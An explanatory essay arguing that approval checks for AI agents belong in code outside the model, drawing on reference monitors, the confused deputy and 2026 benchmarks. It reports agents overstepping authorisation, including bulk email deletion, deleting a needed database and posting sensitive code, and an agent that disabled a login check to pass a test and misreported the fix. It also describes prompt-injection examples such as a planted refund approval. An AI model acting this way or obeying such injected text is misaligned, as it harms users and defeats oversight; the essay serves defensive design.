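# Human approval gates for AI agents: why the check belongs in code outside the model, and what such a check cannot do

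## What an approval gate is and where it can stand

An approval gate is a point where an automated process holds an action until a person approves it. Such gates have become important for AI agents. An agent is a language model that a program runs repeatedly, carrying out the actions the model specifies, which can include sending emails, deleting files, moving money and running other programs. Operators often want someone to review certain actions before they happen.

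They then have to decide how to make the agent wait. They can tell the model in ordinary English to ask first, or they can write code that withholds the action until a person approves, whatever the model outputs. A common design principle favours the code. Judging that principle requires knowing how an agent works, because people use the word "gate" for arrangements that share little except that a person is sometimes asked.

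### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it cannot reach a bank account or a mailbox. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models, explains that the model "never runs anything on its own" and only outputs a structured request, which other software carries out.

That other software is the harness, the program around the model that feeds it text, receives its requests and executes them. A programmer equips the harness with tools, which are operations such as looking up an order, and the harness includes a description of every tool in the text it sends to the model. To request an operation, the model outputs a tool call, which contains the tool's name and arguments. The harness runs the operation, appends the result to the text and sends it all back to the model. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains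 the same cycle for OpenAI's coding agent Codex. The cycle repeats until the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call, and one user request can set off hundreds of calls. The text the model receives at each step is its context, and the cycle of reading the context, choosing a next step and reading the result is its reasoning loop. The harness matters at least as much as the model here. According to Florida Atlantic University's *Harnesses & the Agent Loop*, a different model gives "a different flavour of the same system", while a different harness gives a different system.

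For example, an online shop might have a customer-service agent with two tools, one that looks up orders and one that issues refunds. The shop requires a person to approve any refund above 500 dollars. A customer writes that a 740-dollar coffee machine arrived broken. The harness sends the model the shop's instructions, the two tool descriptions and the customer's message. The model outputs a call to the lookup tool, and the harness fetches the order record and adds it to the model's context. The model then outputs a call to the refund tool for 740 dollars on this order.

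At this moment no money has moved. The model has only written a short piece of text containing a tool name and an amount. The money moves when the harness passes this request to the payment service. The service's confirmation comes back as more text, which the model uses to write the customer an apology. An approval gate acts between the model's request and the payment.

### How an unwanted request comes about

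Sometimes the model will output a refund call that the shop does not want. One cause is prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material the agent reads and the model treats that text as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's AI system to ignore its instructions and approve the candidate. In the shop, a fraudster could place an order and write in the delivery notes that a supervisor has already approved a full refund of 900 dollars. When the agent looks up the order, the harness pastes the note into the context. As David C explains, a model works by predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes the shop's instructions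 from a stranger's note.

An overeager action is one an agent takes in pursuit of the user's task that goes beyond what the user authorised. It can happen without an attacker. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, give the example of a user who asks a coding agent to tidy up a folder. The agent deletes the rubbish, but also an old-looking file that held the only copy of the system's passwords. An action can also be overeager without causing harm. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, imagine a user who asks for suggestions on which emails to delete, and an agent that deletes a few. The emails were promotions the user did not need, but the agent has still overstepped, because being able to delete something is different from having permission to. In the shop, an agent instructed to keep customers happy might refund 620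 dollars to a customer who only asked where a late parcel was.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists two further causes: honest mistakes, where the agent misjudges what an action will affect, and a misaligned model, one that pursues a goal of its own. A gate on the action does not need to tell any of these causes apart, so it can hold a 740-dollar refund whatever led the model to request it.

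### Five places for the 500-dollar rule

The easiest place to put the rule is the prompt, the instructions that the harness adds to the context. The shop writes: "Get a supervisor's approval before refunding more than 500 dollars." Commercial agents use similar instructions. According to Bolin, the Codex harness starts a session by inserting a message that includes instructions on when to ask the user for permission to run a command. The model has to follow the shop's rule every time, even late in long conversations and with customers who plead. It also has to treat the fraudster's delivery note as a claim of approval, not as the approval itself. When a conversation grows too long, Codex replaces it with a shorter version, so a rule that a manager typed in halfway through is lost unless the shorter version keeps it. A limit that exists only as an instruction or a trained habit is a soft constraint,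 and it holds only if the model follows it. If the model outputs the call for 740 dollars anyway, the harness issues the refund, because nothing in its code enforces the rule.

A shop that wants something firmer might add a third tool, "ask for approval", and instruct the model to call it before any large refund. Toolkits for building agents support this. Genkit's *Agent interrupts* describes tools that only put a question to the user, and Anthropic provides one called AskUserQuestion, for which the model writes both the question and the possible answers. Once the model calls the tool, the harness stops until someone replies. But the model still has to call the tool, state the amount and the reason accurately, and follow the answer. If the supervisor says no, it must not call the refund tool, and if the supervisor approves 740 dollars, it must refund exactly that amount. No code links the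 supervisor's answer to the refund tool, so this too is a soft constraint.

This is hard for the supervisor to notice, because the screen shows only the agent's requests and not the refunds it issued without asking. In applications built on Anthropic's toolkit, a question the model chose to ask and a permission request the harness requires both arrive through the same function. A programmer could easily show them to the user in the same kind of window, which would make them harder to tell apart.

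The third option is a check in the harness. When a refund call arrives, a few lines of code read the amount. If it is 500 dollars or less, the harness executes the call. If it is more, the harness stores the call, shows it to a supervisor and executes it only if the supervisor approves. Google's agent toolkit ADK includes a very similar example, in which a one-line function requires confirmation when the amount passed to a tool called "reimburse" exceeds 1,000. This kind of check is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same verdict for the same action and system state and makes no call to a model. Anthropic contrasts such checks with prompting in its documentation for Claude Code, its coding agent. Permission rules there are "enforced by Claude Code, not by the model", whereas instructions in the prompt affect what the model attempts but not what the harness allows.

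With the check in the harness, the shop relies on the code to enforce the rule instead of relying on the model to obey it. The code has to read the right field and handle a refund in yen. It also has to catch split payments, since two refunds of 370 dollars will pass a check that looks at one call at a time. Every route to the money has to go through the check, because a forgotten store-credit tool or a general tool for running commands can bypass it. In computer security, a mechanism that checks every access and resists tampering is called a reference monitor. The check's position within the harness also matters. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* warns that when agents hand work to one another, checks on incoming messages run only for the first agent in the chain, and checks on final output run only for the agent that produces it. It therefore advises putting validation next to the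 tool that causes the effect. If the shop's front-desk agent passes complaints to a separate refunds agent, the 500-dollar check belongs on the refund tool itself.

A second model can also review each request before the harness executes it. Claude Code's auto mode works roughly this way. Anthropic describes a separate model that takes the place of a human approver and decides whether to allow or block actions the harness does not already treat as safe. It reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but the harness removes the agent's own prose and the tool results so that they can't influence the reviewer. In the shop, the harness would have to send every refund to the reviewer and act on the verdict, and the reviewer would have to judge correctly. A reviewer is an odd choice for this rule, because comparing 740 with 500 doesn't require a model, and the rule demands approval by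 a person. A reviewer makes more sense for a vaguer rule, such as "send suspicious refunds to a supervisor", where it could choose which refunds a person sees.

Last, the payment service can enforce the rule, outside the agent system. The service rejects any refund above 500 dollars unless the request carries proof of approval, for example a digitally signed record that a named supervisor approved 740 dollars for this order. Neither a bug in the harness nor a second agent that a colleague connected without any check can then bypass the rule, because the service applies it to every caller. This works only if the agent cannot produce the proof itself, so supervisors must approve through an account that neither the model nor its tools can use. The service must also match the proof to the exact order and amount and accept it only once. The shop must have no other way of paying people, such as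 a gift-card supplier with its own login.

Some agents already leave enforcement to outside services. The Codex sandbox restricts what commands can touch, but it covers only Codex's own command tool. Bolin points out that tools from outside servers have to provide their own guardrails. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes a server that interrupts a tool call and sends the user to a flow outside the agent's channel to authorise something or to pay.

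### Where the check stands and who decides

Where an approval check runs and who or what decides on a given refund are separate questions, though people who discuss approval systems often confuse them. A check inside the acting model's reasoning loop takes effect only if the model acts on it, while a check outside the loop takes effect whatever the model outputs. With either placement, the decision can come from a fixed rule, a person or another model.

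| Who decides | Check inside the loop | Check outside the loop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed rule | The prompt forbids refunds above 500 dollars | The harness rejects every refund above 500 dollars |
| A person | The prompt tells the model to ask a supervisor | The harness or the payment service holds the refund until a supervisor approves |
| Another model | The prompt tells the model to consult a reviewer model | The harness sends the refund to a reviewer model and follows its verdict |

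The phrase "human in the loop" fits both cells in the row for a person, but only in the right-hand one does a supervisor's refusal stop the payment. A check outside the loop also need not involve a person. OpenAI describes the pause in its toolkit as an opportunity for "a person or policy" to approve or reject. Its sample program pauses the run before cancelling a customer's order, prints that the call requires approval, and on the next line approves it automatically. That is fine for sample code, but it shows how a programmer could build a perfectly enforced pause with nobody there to approve or reject the call.

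The code in a human approval gate decides only whether to ask a person and whether to execute a tool call if the person doesn't approve it. Strands Agents' *Human in the Loop* shows the pattern as a flow chart. If a tool call is on the allowed list or already trusted, the harness executes it. Otherwise, the harness asks a person and cancels the call if the person refuses. The programmer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. In an expense-approval example from Cloudflare, the program waits up to seven days and then stops with an error instead of paying.

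The supervisor decides whether the customer with the broken coffee machine deserves 740 dollars, and the code contributes to that decision only by displaying the request. Even a gate that works perfectly guarantees only that no refund above 500 dollars goes out without a recorded approval. The supervisor can still approve a fraudulent claim, and a wrongful refund of 480 dollars never reaches the supervisor.

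## The security argument for keeping the gate outside the model

The argument for putting the gate in code comes from computer security and is about fifty years older than AI agents. In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, so someone without clearance might run programs on a machine that held secret files. The Air Force hired James Anderson's company to work out how to do this securely. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) assumed that some users would be malicious and could write any program they liked. Commercial systems of the time could not withstand such users because their designers had planned only for accidents.

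### The reference monitor

Anderson's proposal was the reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the user behind it may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

- The system must always invoke it. If some programs can skip the check, security depends on those programs too, and they have to meet the same requirements.
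- It must be tamper-proof, because a check that an attacker can alter protects nothing.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Otherwise nobody can know that it works in every case.

Anderson applied these requirements to a real machine, the HIS 635 with its GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. To read from a device, though, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the register's check suspended, so the machine did not always invoke the check. Treating the operating system itself as the check would not have met the requirements either, because it ran to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, which Anderson considered far too many to analyse, and testers had broken into it several times.

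Three years later, Saltzer and Schroeder collected eight design principles for protection mechanisms in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. They offered the principles as warnings of likely trouble rather than absolute rules. Four of them matter most for an approval gate.

Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object, including during start-up, recovery and maintenance. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that remember the result of an earlier check, because the authority behind it may have changed. If a supervisor clicks "always allow" on Monday, the gate relies on a remembered result for the rest of the week.

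Economy of mechanism means keeping the design small and simple. A mistake that opens an unwanted path doesn't show up in normal use, because ordinary users don't try that path. Suppose the online shop's 500-dollar gate ignores currency. It will let through a refund of 450 pounds without approval, even though that is worth more than 500 dollars, and no customer will complain. Somebody has to find the mistake by reading the code, which is easier when the code is short.

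Under the principle of fail-safe defaults, the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A mistake in a list of permitted actions usually blocks something legitimate, and someone soon complains, whereas a mistake in a list of forbidden actions lets something through, possibly for years. The harness would therefore block a new store-credit tool until a programmer added it to the permitted list. The gate should also fail closed, refusing the refund if the check crashes or the supervisor never answers.

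Separation of privilege means requiring two keys held by different parties, as with a bank's safe-deposit box, so that no single accident or deception is enough to gain access. In the shop, the model supplies the request and the supervisor supplies the approval. If the model can also produce the approval, a single error or deception affecting the model can be enough to let an action through.

Saltzer and Schroeder described something close to an approval gate. Their glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule people must follow before they get access, which introduces "an opportunity for human judgment about the need for access".

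### Which parts the shop has to trust

The trusted computing base is all the parts of a system whose failure could break its security policy. "Trusted" means only that the system depends on these parts, whether or not they are trustworthy. Everything outside the base can misbehave without breaking the policy, so designers try to keep the base small.

The trusted base, meaning the parts that must work correctly for the gate to be secure, is rarely as small as one would like. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for running agents with restricted permissions, lists its full trusted base, which includes the Python interpreter, the storage system, the host operating system and the human operator when accepting an approval, but not the model's output. *Kairos* (2026) has a smaller trusted base, made up of the monitor, the layer that isolates the agent, and the host computer. It assumes that the agent,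 including its model, may be fully hostile. Under that assumption it still promises that every effect leaving the isolated environment passes through the monitor, that no effect becomes irreversible before the monitor releases it, and that nobody outside ever observes an effect the monitor refused. These promises hold even if the monitor decides badly, because they cover only whether effects must go through it, not whether its decisions are right.

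*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on agents, puts the model's weights and the system prompt inside the trusted base, although it also calls the model an "untrusted code generator" whose outputs need validation. These positions are compatible because whether the model has to be trusted depends on the policy. An approval gate removes the model from the trusted base only for the rule that the gate enforces. For example, a payment service can block every refund above 500 dollars that has no recorded approval, whichever model the shop uses. The model still decides every claim below 500 dollars alone, so the shop is trusting it if the policy is that customers receive only the refunds they deserve.

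### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so the company had given it permission to write there. The same directory held the billing records. One user learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to send its debugging output there. Because the compiler had permission to write in that directory, the operating system let it overwrite the bills.

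The compiler used its own authority on the user's behalf to write to a billing file that the user had no authority over. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, the company and the user, and had no way to keep them apart. Patching the rules didn't help much. At one point the rule for when a program could open a file contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s, and each new clause either opened a security hole or broke a legitimate program. Hardy's solution was the capability, an unforgeable token that both identifies a file and lets its holder write to it. The compiler would hold one capability for its statistics file, and the user would supply another for the debugging output. A user without a capability for the billing file could not make the compiler write debugging output there.

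The shop's refund agent is in a similar position to the compiler, because the shop gives it access to the payment service and customers give it text. David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and argues that the risk can't be eliminated as it can in ordinary software. Hardy's compiler opened its two files at separate places in its code, so a programmer could attach a different authority to each. A model has no such places because it receives the shop's instructions and the fraudster's delivery note as one text.

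Programmers stopped older injection attacks with structural fixes. In SQL injection, for example, an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that trying to recognise malicious input did not solve this. Parameterised queries did, by fixing the structure of the command before adding the user's input. They work because SQL's grammar separates commands from data, and English has no equivalent.

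David C therefore advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools, and to constrain the system's actions with safeguards that don't use a language model. He also cites a rule of thumb from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A customer can't issue refunds, so an agent that has just read a customer's note shouldn't be able to issue them on its own.

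*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) includes a mathematical version of a similar idea. Its "capability monitor" tracks which tools the agent has. When the agent reads untrusted text, the monitor removes the same set of tools whatever the text says, so an attacker can't word the text in a way that lets the agent keep more of them.

A gate can also become a confused deputy. If the refund call has an "approved" field that the model fills in, a gate that relies on that field lets whoever last influenced the model use the supervisor's authority. Supervisors therefore have to approve refunds through an account that the model can't use.

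### The argument in steps

1. The shop wants a guarantee that certain actions never happen without a person's approval.
2. A mechanism can guarantee this only if the system always invokes it, the agent cannot alter it, and people can analyse it well enough to know that it works.
3. The agent reads text that strangers can write, and it can also misjudge its task without any help from them.
4. A model with an instruction to ask first does not meet the three requirements.
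5. An instruction to the model therefore cannot provide the guarantee.
6. A short piece of code that stands on every route to the action, and takes approvals from a channel closed to the model, can meet the requirements.
7. The rule therefore belongs in code of this kind, and any instruction to the model is an addition to it.

The argument applies only where someone wants a guarantee. A prompt is good enough for a rule that the agent should ask before using an informal greeting. Most of the dispute is about whether a model fails the requirements and whether code meets them.

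### A model against the three requirements

A rule in the prompt doesn't meet the requirement that the system always invoke the check, because nothing makes the model apply the rule at every step. The model can produce the refund call without applying the rule, just as GCOS III could reach memory while the register's check was suspended.

The model isn't tamper-proof either, because everything it reads, including a fraudster's delivery note, feeds into its decision. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) applied Anderson's requirements to four kinds of defence that work through the model's input, including system-prompt rules and training the model to rank the operator's instructions above other text. They judged that none was tamper-proof or verifiable, and that the training-based ones were at best partly resistant to bypass. They based these judgments on reasoning about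 the designs, but experimental evidence supports them. According to Narisetty and colleagues, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences against prompt injection, most of which were originally reported to allow almost no successful attacks. Attackers who knew how each defence worked succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

A large model's behaviour depends on billions of numerical weights, and nobody can read through them and list the inputs that will lead to an unapproved refund. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025), in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, say that no one can prove that a language model will always enforce a policy. They compare relying on a model to building memory protection on a hardware switch that only works some of the time. The shop's 500-dollar check compares two numbers, so a programmer can go through the edge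 cases, such as a missing or negative amount, in an afternoon.

Code can fail these requirements as well. *Causality Laundering* (2026) argues that its gate, ARM, meets all three because it runs in a separate process from the model, people can test its four layers of rules one at a time, and it is the only proxy between the model and the tools. The last claim holds "under the deployment model", so it depends on how an operator connects the system as much as on ARM's code.

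Operators do leave gaps in these checks. Li and colleagues tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, and found that each agent's most permissive mode let a shell command write files outside the working folder. Gemini CLI's dedicated file tool refused such writes. In all five runs with a real model, Gemini CLI wrote the forbidden file through the shell, in four of them after the file tool had refused. The file tool's check was outside the model and worked correctly, but it covered only one of the routes for writing files. Li and colleagues conclude that placing a check outside the model is "necessary but not sufficient".

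### What small failure rates add up to

Even a model that almost always obeys the approval rule is likely to break it at least once over enough large refunds. As a hypothetical example, suppose a shop's model breaks the rule with probability *p* on each large refund, independently of the others. The probability of at least one breach in *n* refunds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If the model obeys 99% of the time, the probability over 200 refunds is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%.

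| How often the model obeys (invented) | At least one breach in 200 refunds | At least one breach in 10,000 refunds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 99% | 87% | almost certain |
| 99.9% | 18% | almost certain |
| 99.99% | 2% | 63% |

Testing can't easily show that a model belongs in the bottom row. Suppose the shop runs 3,000 trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, this would still happen about 5% of the time (0.999^3000), so the trials show only that the rate is probably below 0.1%, with 95% confidence. A rate just under 0.1% still means nearly an 18% chance of a breach in 200 refunds. Reducing that chance to 1% would require a failure rate of about one in 20,000 refunds, and demonstrating that rate would take roughly 60,000 clean trials. Small experiments show much less. Li and colleagues note that five successes in five runs are compatible with a true success rate as low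 as 57%, so they report only that no exception occurred in those runs.

All of this assumes that the trials resemble the real work, but they may not when there is an attacker. Anderson made the same complaint about the military's "tiger teams", which tested computers by trying to break into them. If a team failed to break in, the system's security was still unknown.

The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which a model's failures probably aren't. Suppose the shop handles 200 large refunds a day. On nine days out of ten the model never breaks the rule, but on the tenth a persuasive fraud script is circulating and the model breaks the rule on 10% of large refunds. The average failure rate is still 1%, or two breaches a day. But the chance of any breach on a given day is about 10%, compared with 87% if failures were independent, and a bad day has around 20 breaches. Correlation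 also weakens the test results, because 3,000 clean trials on good days provide very little evidence about how the model behaves on bad ones.

Narisetty and colleagues quote success rates for attackers trying to inject instructions into a coding agent that used Claude Opus 4.5, an older Anthropic model. The attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rates for ten and a hundred would be about 38% and 99%. The measured rates are lower, which suggests that the model resisted well in some situations and poorly in others. Even so, an attacker who could try a hundred times usually succeeded.

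Attackers also don't choose their attempts at random. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that a monitor that correctly refuses unauthorised access 99% of the time leaves 1% for someone to exploit. A fraudster who finds a delivery note that works will use it again, including on every other shop that runs the same model.

### Bugs, randomness and analysis

Code has bugs too. The gate that ignores currency will pass every refund of 450 pounds, so its failures are perfectly correlated. Enforcement software can also be large. *AgentKernel* (2026), a proposed operating system for agents, acknowledges that its trusted base is large, spans several kinds of software and includes two language models used as classifiers. Anderson would probably have objected to it for the same reasons he objected to GCOS III.

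But a fix to a short check is easier to confirm than a fix to a model. A programmer can find the currency bug by reading the code, fix it and confirm that it is gone. A developer who finds a delivery note that fools the model can train the model to resist it, but has no comparable way to confirm that a reworded note won't work.

The code's failures also have different causes from the model's. Suppose, with invented figures again, that the model requests an unapproved large refund once in 100 cases, and that a bug in the gate affects one large refund in 1,000. If the two are unrelated, an unapproved refund gets through about once in 100,000 cases, so the chance of at least one in 200 refunds is about 0.2%. If the shop had used a second copy of the model as its check, the same delivery note might have led both copies to make the same mistake, and the rate could have stayed close to one in 100.

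This independence disappears once an attacker knows about the bug. A fraudster who discovers that the gate ignores currency will try to get the agent to request the refund in pounds. The gate can then stop the fraud only if its code is correct, and the shop can't know that unless somebody can analyse the code.

There is a little experimental evidence on how well checks in code withstand attackers who know about them. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, a system that checks each tool call against explicit rules, on an agent built around a small open model. Attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time on average without Progent and 4.2% with it. An attack written to get round Progent did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. They tried only one hand-written attack template on one weak model, and they say the result is consistent with enforcement in code being harder to attack but doesn't establish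 that it is.

Code gives the same answer every time and a model doesn't, so a programmer who has tested a case once knows the gate's verdict for that case. People often use this determinism to argue for code, but the argument is weaker than it sounds because the verdict can be consistently wrong. If a programmer types a limit of 5,000 instead of 500, the gate will pass the 740-dollar refund every time.

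A model can be deterministic as well. The software that runs a model normally chooses each token partly at random, but an operator can switch this off. If the computation is also repeatable, the same text always produces the same output, so a model that ignored the fraudster's note yesterday will ignore the identical note today. But if the fraudster changes one word, the model has a new input, and nobody can work out from its weights what it will do. Removing the randomness doesn't solve two of the problems that Christodorescu and colleagues raise. Nobody can prove that the model will follow a policy, and attackers can still search systematically for inputs that defeat it.

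A check can also be random and still be easy to analyse. Suppose the shop's gate holds every refund above 500 dollars and, to catch smaller frauds, a random 5% of the rest. It may hold one 300-dollar refund and let the next one through. But anyone who reads the code can see that it holds every refund above 500 dollars, and can calculate that a fraudster making a hundred 300-dollar claims has less than a 1% chance of avoiding the supervisor every time. Being easy to analyse and failing independently of the model therefore matter more for a gate than being deterministic.

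*Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) accepts randomness in the model on similar grounds. It aims instead to make the model's outputs pass through enforcement code before they can have any effect.

Any proof about a gate depends on facts outside the gate. *L3M* (2026), a harness designed for formal verification, requires each proof to state any assumptions it makes about how the outside world behaves. An engineer can then check each assumption. For the shop, the assumptions might be that the payment service accepts requests only through the gate, that the agent can't use a supervisor's account, and that the amount field is always in dollars.

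## What agents do when a limit is only an instruction

An instruction can't guarantee that an agent will wait for approval, but a shop might accept that if agents nearly always obeyed. In 2026, several researchers measured how often agents take unauthorised actions when no code blocks them. Their results range from almost never to almost always. Much of the difference comes from the situation and from how clearly the agent was told its limit.

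### How often agents overstep

The broadest measurement is AuthorizationBench, which Zhang and colleagues built from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding what a user had asked for. Each case specifies the user's instruction, what counts as finishing the task, and which action would go beyond the user's permission. In one case, the user asks an agent to find out why a program won't compile and to consult a forum. The agent found the fix, but it also used the user's account to post a reply containing sensitive code. The benchmark scores task completion and overstepping separately, so it recorded both in this run.

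They then turned the 44 cases into 286 tasks, in areas from travel to healthcare, by varying the setting, the stakes and the pressure on the agent. The agents worked with simulated services that let the forbidden action go through, and a simulated user replied if an agent asked a question. Four models, each at low and high reasoning effort, ran in three harnesses, giving 24 configurations and 6,864 runs. A language model judged whether each run contained the forbidden action. A person labelled 100 runs without seeing its verdicts and agreed with it on 97.

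Agents took an unauthorised action in 19.2% of runs. The rate was lowest, at 10.5%, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at high effort in OpenAI's own toolkit, and highest, at 26.6%, for the Chinese model GLM 5.3 in the same toolkit.

Across the 24 configurations, the share of tasks an agent completed did not correlate with the share in which it overstepped. This is weak evidence about capability in general, because the tasks were short and three of the four models completed about 95% of them. More reasoning didn't reliably reduce overstepping. The overall rate was 19.3% at low effort and 19.1% at high effort, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rate fell from 17.0% to 13.9%, while Claude Sonnet 5's rose from 16.2% to 19.6%.

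Zhang and colleagues also ran 30 of the tasks three times in every configuration. In 24.3% of these combinations of agent and task, the agent overstepped at least once. If each run had independently had a 19.2% chance of overstepping, the figure would have been about 47%. An agent that oversteps on a task therefore tends to do so again when it repeats that task. A shop that repeatedly tests its agent on the same few refunds will learn little about how it handles other refunds.

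Qu and colleagues' benchmark covers coding agents only. Its 500 scenarios contain traps, such as a file that the agent has no reason to delete, and ordinary program code checks afterwards whether the agent fell into one. Qu and colleagues made about 7,500 runs with four harnesses and six models, three of which ran in every harness:

| Harness | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
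| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same Claude model overstepped 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent. OpenHands completed slightly more of the tasks than the other three agents, so doing less work doesn't explain its low rates of overstepping. Qu and colleagues attribute them to a design that asks the user whether to continue.

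Qu and colleagues had switched off interactive confirmation for the tests, so this result is not evidence for approval gates. Some other feature of OpenHands held the agent back, such as the instructions it gives the model or the way it runs the loop. OpenHands' advantage did not carry over to AuthorizationBench, where agents overstepped in 18.1% of runs in OpenHands and in 19.6% and 19.7% in the other two harnesses. The two groups used different versions, models and tasks, and any of these could explain the discrepancy.

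Neither benchmark predicts how often an agent will overstep in ordinary work. Zhang and colleagues started from known failures, and each of their tasks puts some pressure on the agent to overstep. They also added no text that named the forbidden action or warned against it, so the agents had to infer the limit from the request. A shop that states its limit, such as "get a supervisor's approval above 500 dollars", can reasonably expect its agent to overstep less often.

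### Reading the scope too broadly

Qu and colleagues tested how much it helps to state the limit. They wrote two versions of each of 76 scenarios, identical except that one stated what the user had consented to. Removing that statement raised the share of scenarios in which Claude Code overstepped from 0% to 17.1% with GLM-4.6, from 3.9% to 15.8% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and from 3.9% to 21.1% with MiniMax-M2.7.

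But clear instructions made little difference in the full set of 500 scenarios, where Qu and colleagues also varied the wording, the files and the distractions. Claude Code with GLM-4.6 overstepped in 14.4% of scenarios with no statement of scope and in 11.8% of those that explicitly marked things as out of scope, a difference that could easily be chance. Qu and colleagues treat the earlier, larger effect as an upper bound because it comes from a small hand-picked set. A clear statement of the limit seems to help a lot in some situations and very little in others.

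An explicit limit can fail to stop an agent. In one run, GLM-4.6 in OpenHands was asked to do a clean-up and told what was out of scope. It decided that a folder containing a file marked "do not delete" was all temporary leftovers, and deleted the folder along with a database file that the company needed for legal compliance.

In another run, the user asked an agent to make a failing test pass. The test was failing because a login check rejected it. The agent made it pass by rewriting the check to let everyone through, which the user hadn't asked for. It left a comment where the real check should have gone and told the user that it had found and fixed the root cause.

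Agents can treat a question as an instruction. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway and had a second model play the user and write the results of the agent's tool calls from there, so that the agent would be less likely to notice a test. In one set of runs, the user only asked "how" and "why" questions. Kimi K3 still changed files in 31 of 100 sessions, DeepSeek V4 Pro in 15 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra in 6. When asked how feasible a change would be, DeepSeek replied, "It's fully feasible — I've implemented it locally." Some of the counted edits only touched comments or notes, which led a person who checked ten of the sessions to disagree with the automated judge on three.

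Neither these users nor anything the agents read was malicious. Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary pressures with attacks, using 87 pairs of tasks that differed only in the source of the pressure. In one task of each pair, the pressure came from something innocent, like a vague request or a proper procedure that took more steps than a shortcut. In the other, it came from planted text that ordered the forbidden action or forged permission for it. Agents overstepped in 23.5% of runs under the ordinary pressures and in 17.6% under the attacks.

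Much of the overstepping happens without an attack, so a shop can't rely on detecting attacks to prevent it. Attackers may still be as great a danger, because the planted texts were fixed in advance, whereas a real fraudster can keep rewriting a delivery note until it works.

An agent can also read a rule too broadly. Dhuri (2026), in *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, tested a 278-word rules file of the kind that programming teams write for coding agents. Under one rule, operations that a caller might repeat, such as payments, had to require a unique key from the caller so that a repeated request would take effect only once. Codex CLI applied this rule to parts of the program that the task hadn't mentioned. It scored 99.0% on Dhuri's hidden tests when it had no rules file, but only 67.7% when it had this one. For each of the other three agents, adding the file moved the score by less than 2.5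 percentage points.

Codex CLI's reading was defensible, since the file required agents to choose the strictest reading of anything ambiguous. But it also required them to implement exactly what the task asked, and Dhuri hadn't noticed that the two rules could conflict. A programmer who puts a rule into code has to settle such questions once. If the rule stays in English, the model settles them again each time it reads the file, and switching models may change the answer.

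### Forgetting the instruction

An agent can understand a limit and later lose it. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent called OpenClaw to go through an email inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. Yue's instruction ended "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026), but the agent began deleting emails in bulk.

Yue attributes what happened to compaction, in which the harness shortens an overlong conversation. The inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the shortened version kept the main task but not the instruction to wait, so the agent carried on with the task. No attacker was involved, and on this account the model didn't disobey the instruction, because it was no longer in the text the model was reading.

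International Business Times UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* reports that Yue had tested the arrangement for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, and that its success there had left Yue overconfident. Fortune (2026) also reports that Yue called it a "rookie mistake". The small inbox presumably never filled the context, so those weeks of testing would not have shown how compaction affected the arrangement.

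Yue's typed messages failed to stop the agent too. A screenshot shows Yue writing "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW" over about two minutes while the agent went on issuing commands. Yue had to run to the computer to stop it. It isn't clear whether the harness had passed these messages to the model in time. Either way, a typed "stop" is just another instruction unless the harness is programmed to end the loop when it receives one.

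Harnesses can make this kind of forgetting less likely. Tom's Hardware says that OpenClaw has a memory file that effectively survives compaction, and that the agent added to it after the incident. A shop's standing rule about refunds would be safer in that file than in the middle of a conversation. But the file only keeps the rule available for the model to read, and the model can still break it.

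No one knows how often agents forget a limit in this way. AuthorizationBench includes tasks with a lot of material to read, but its runs stop after five minutes or 35 turns. Zhang and colleagues say that failures that develop over days or across repeated sessions may not show up in it.

### Treating an obstacle as a problem to solve

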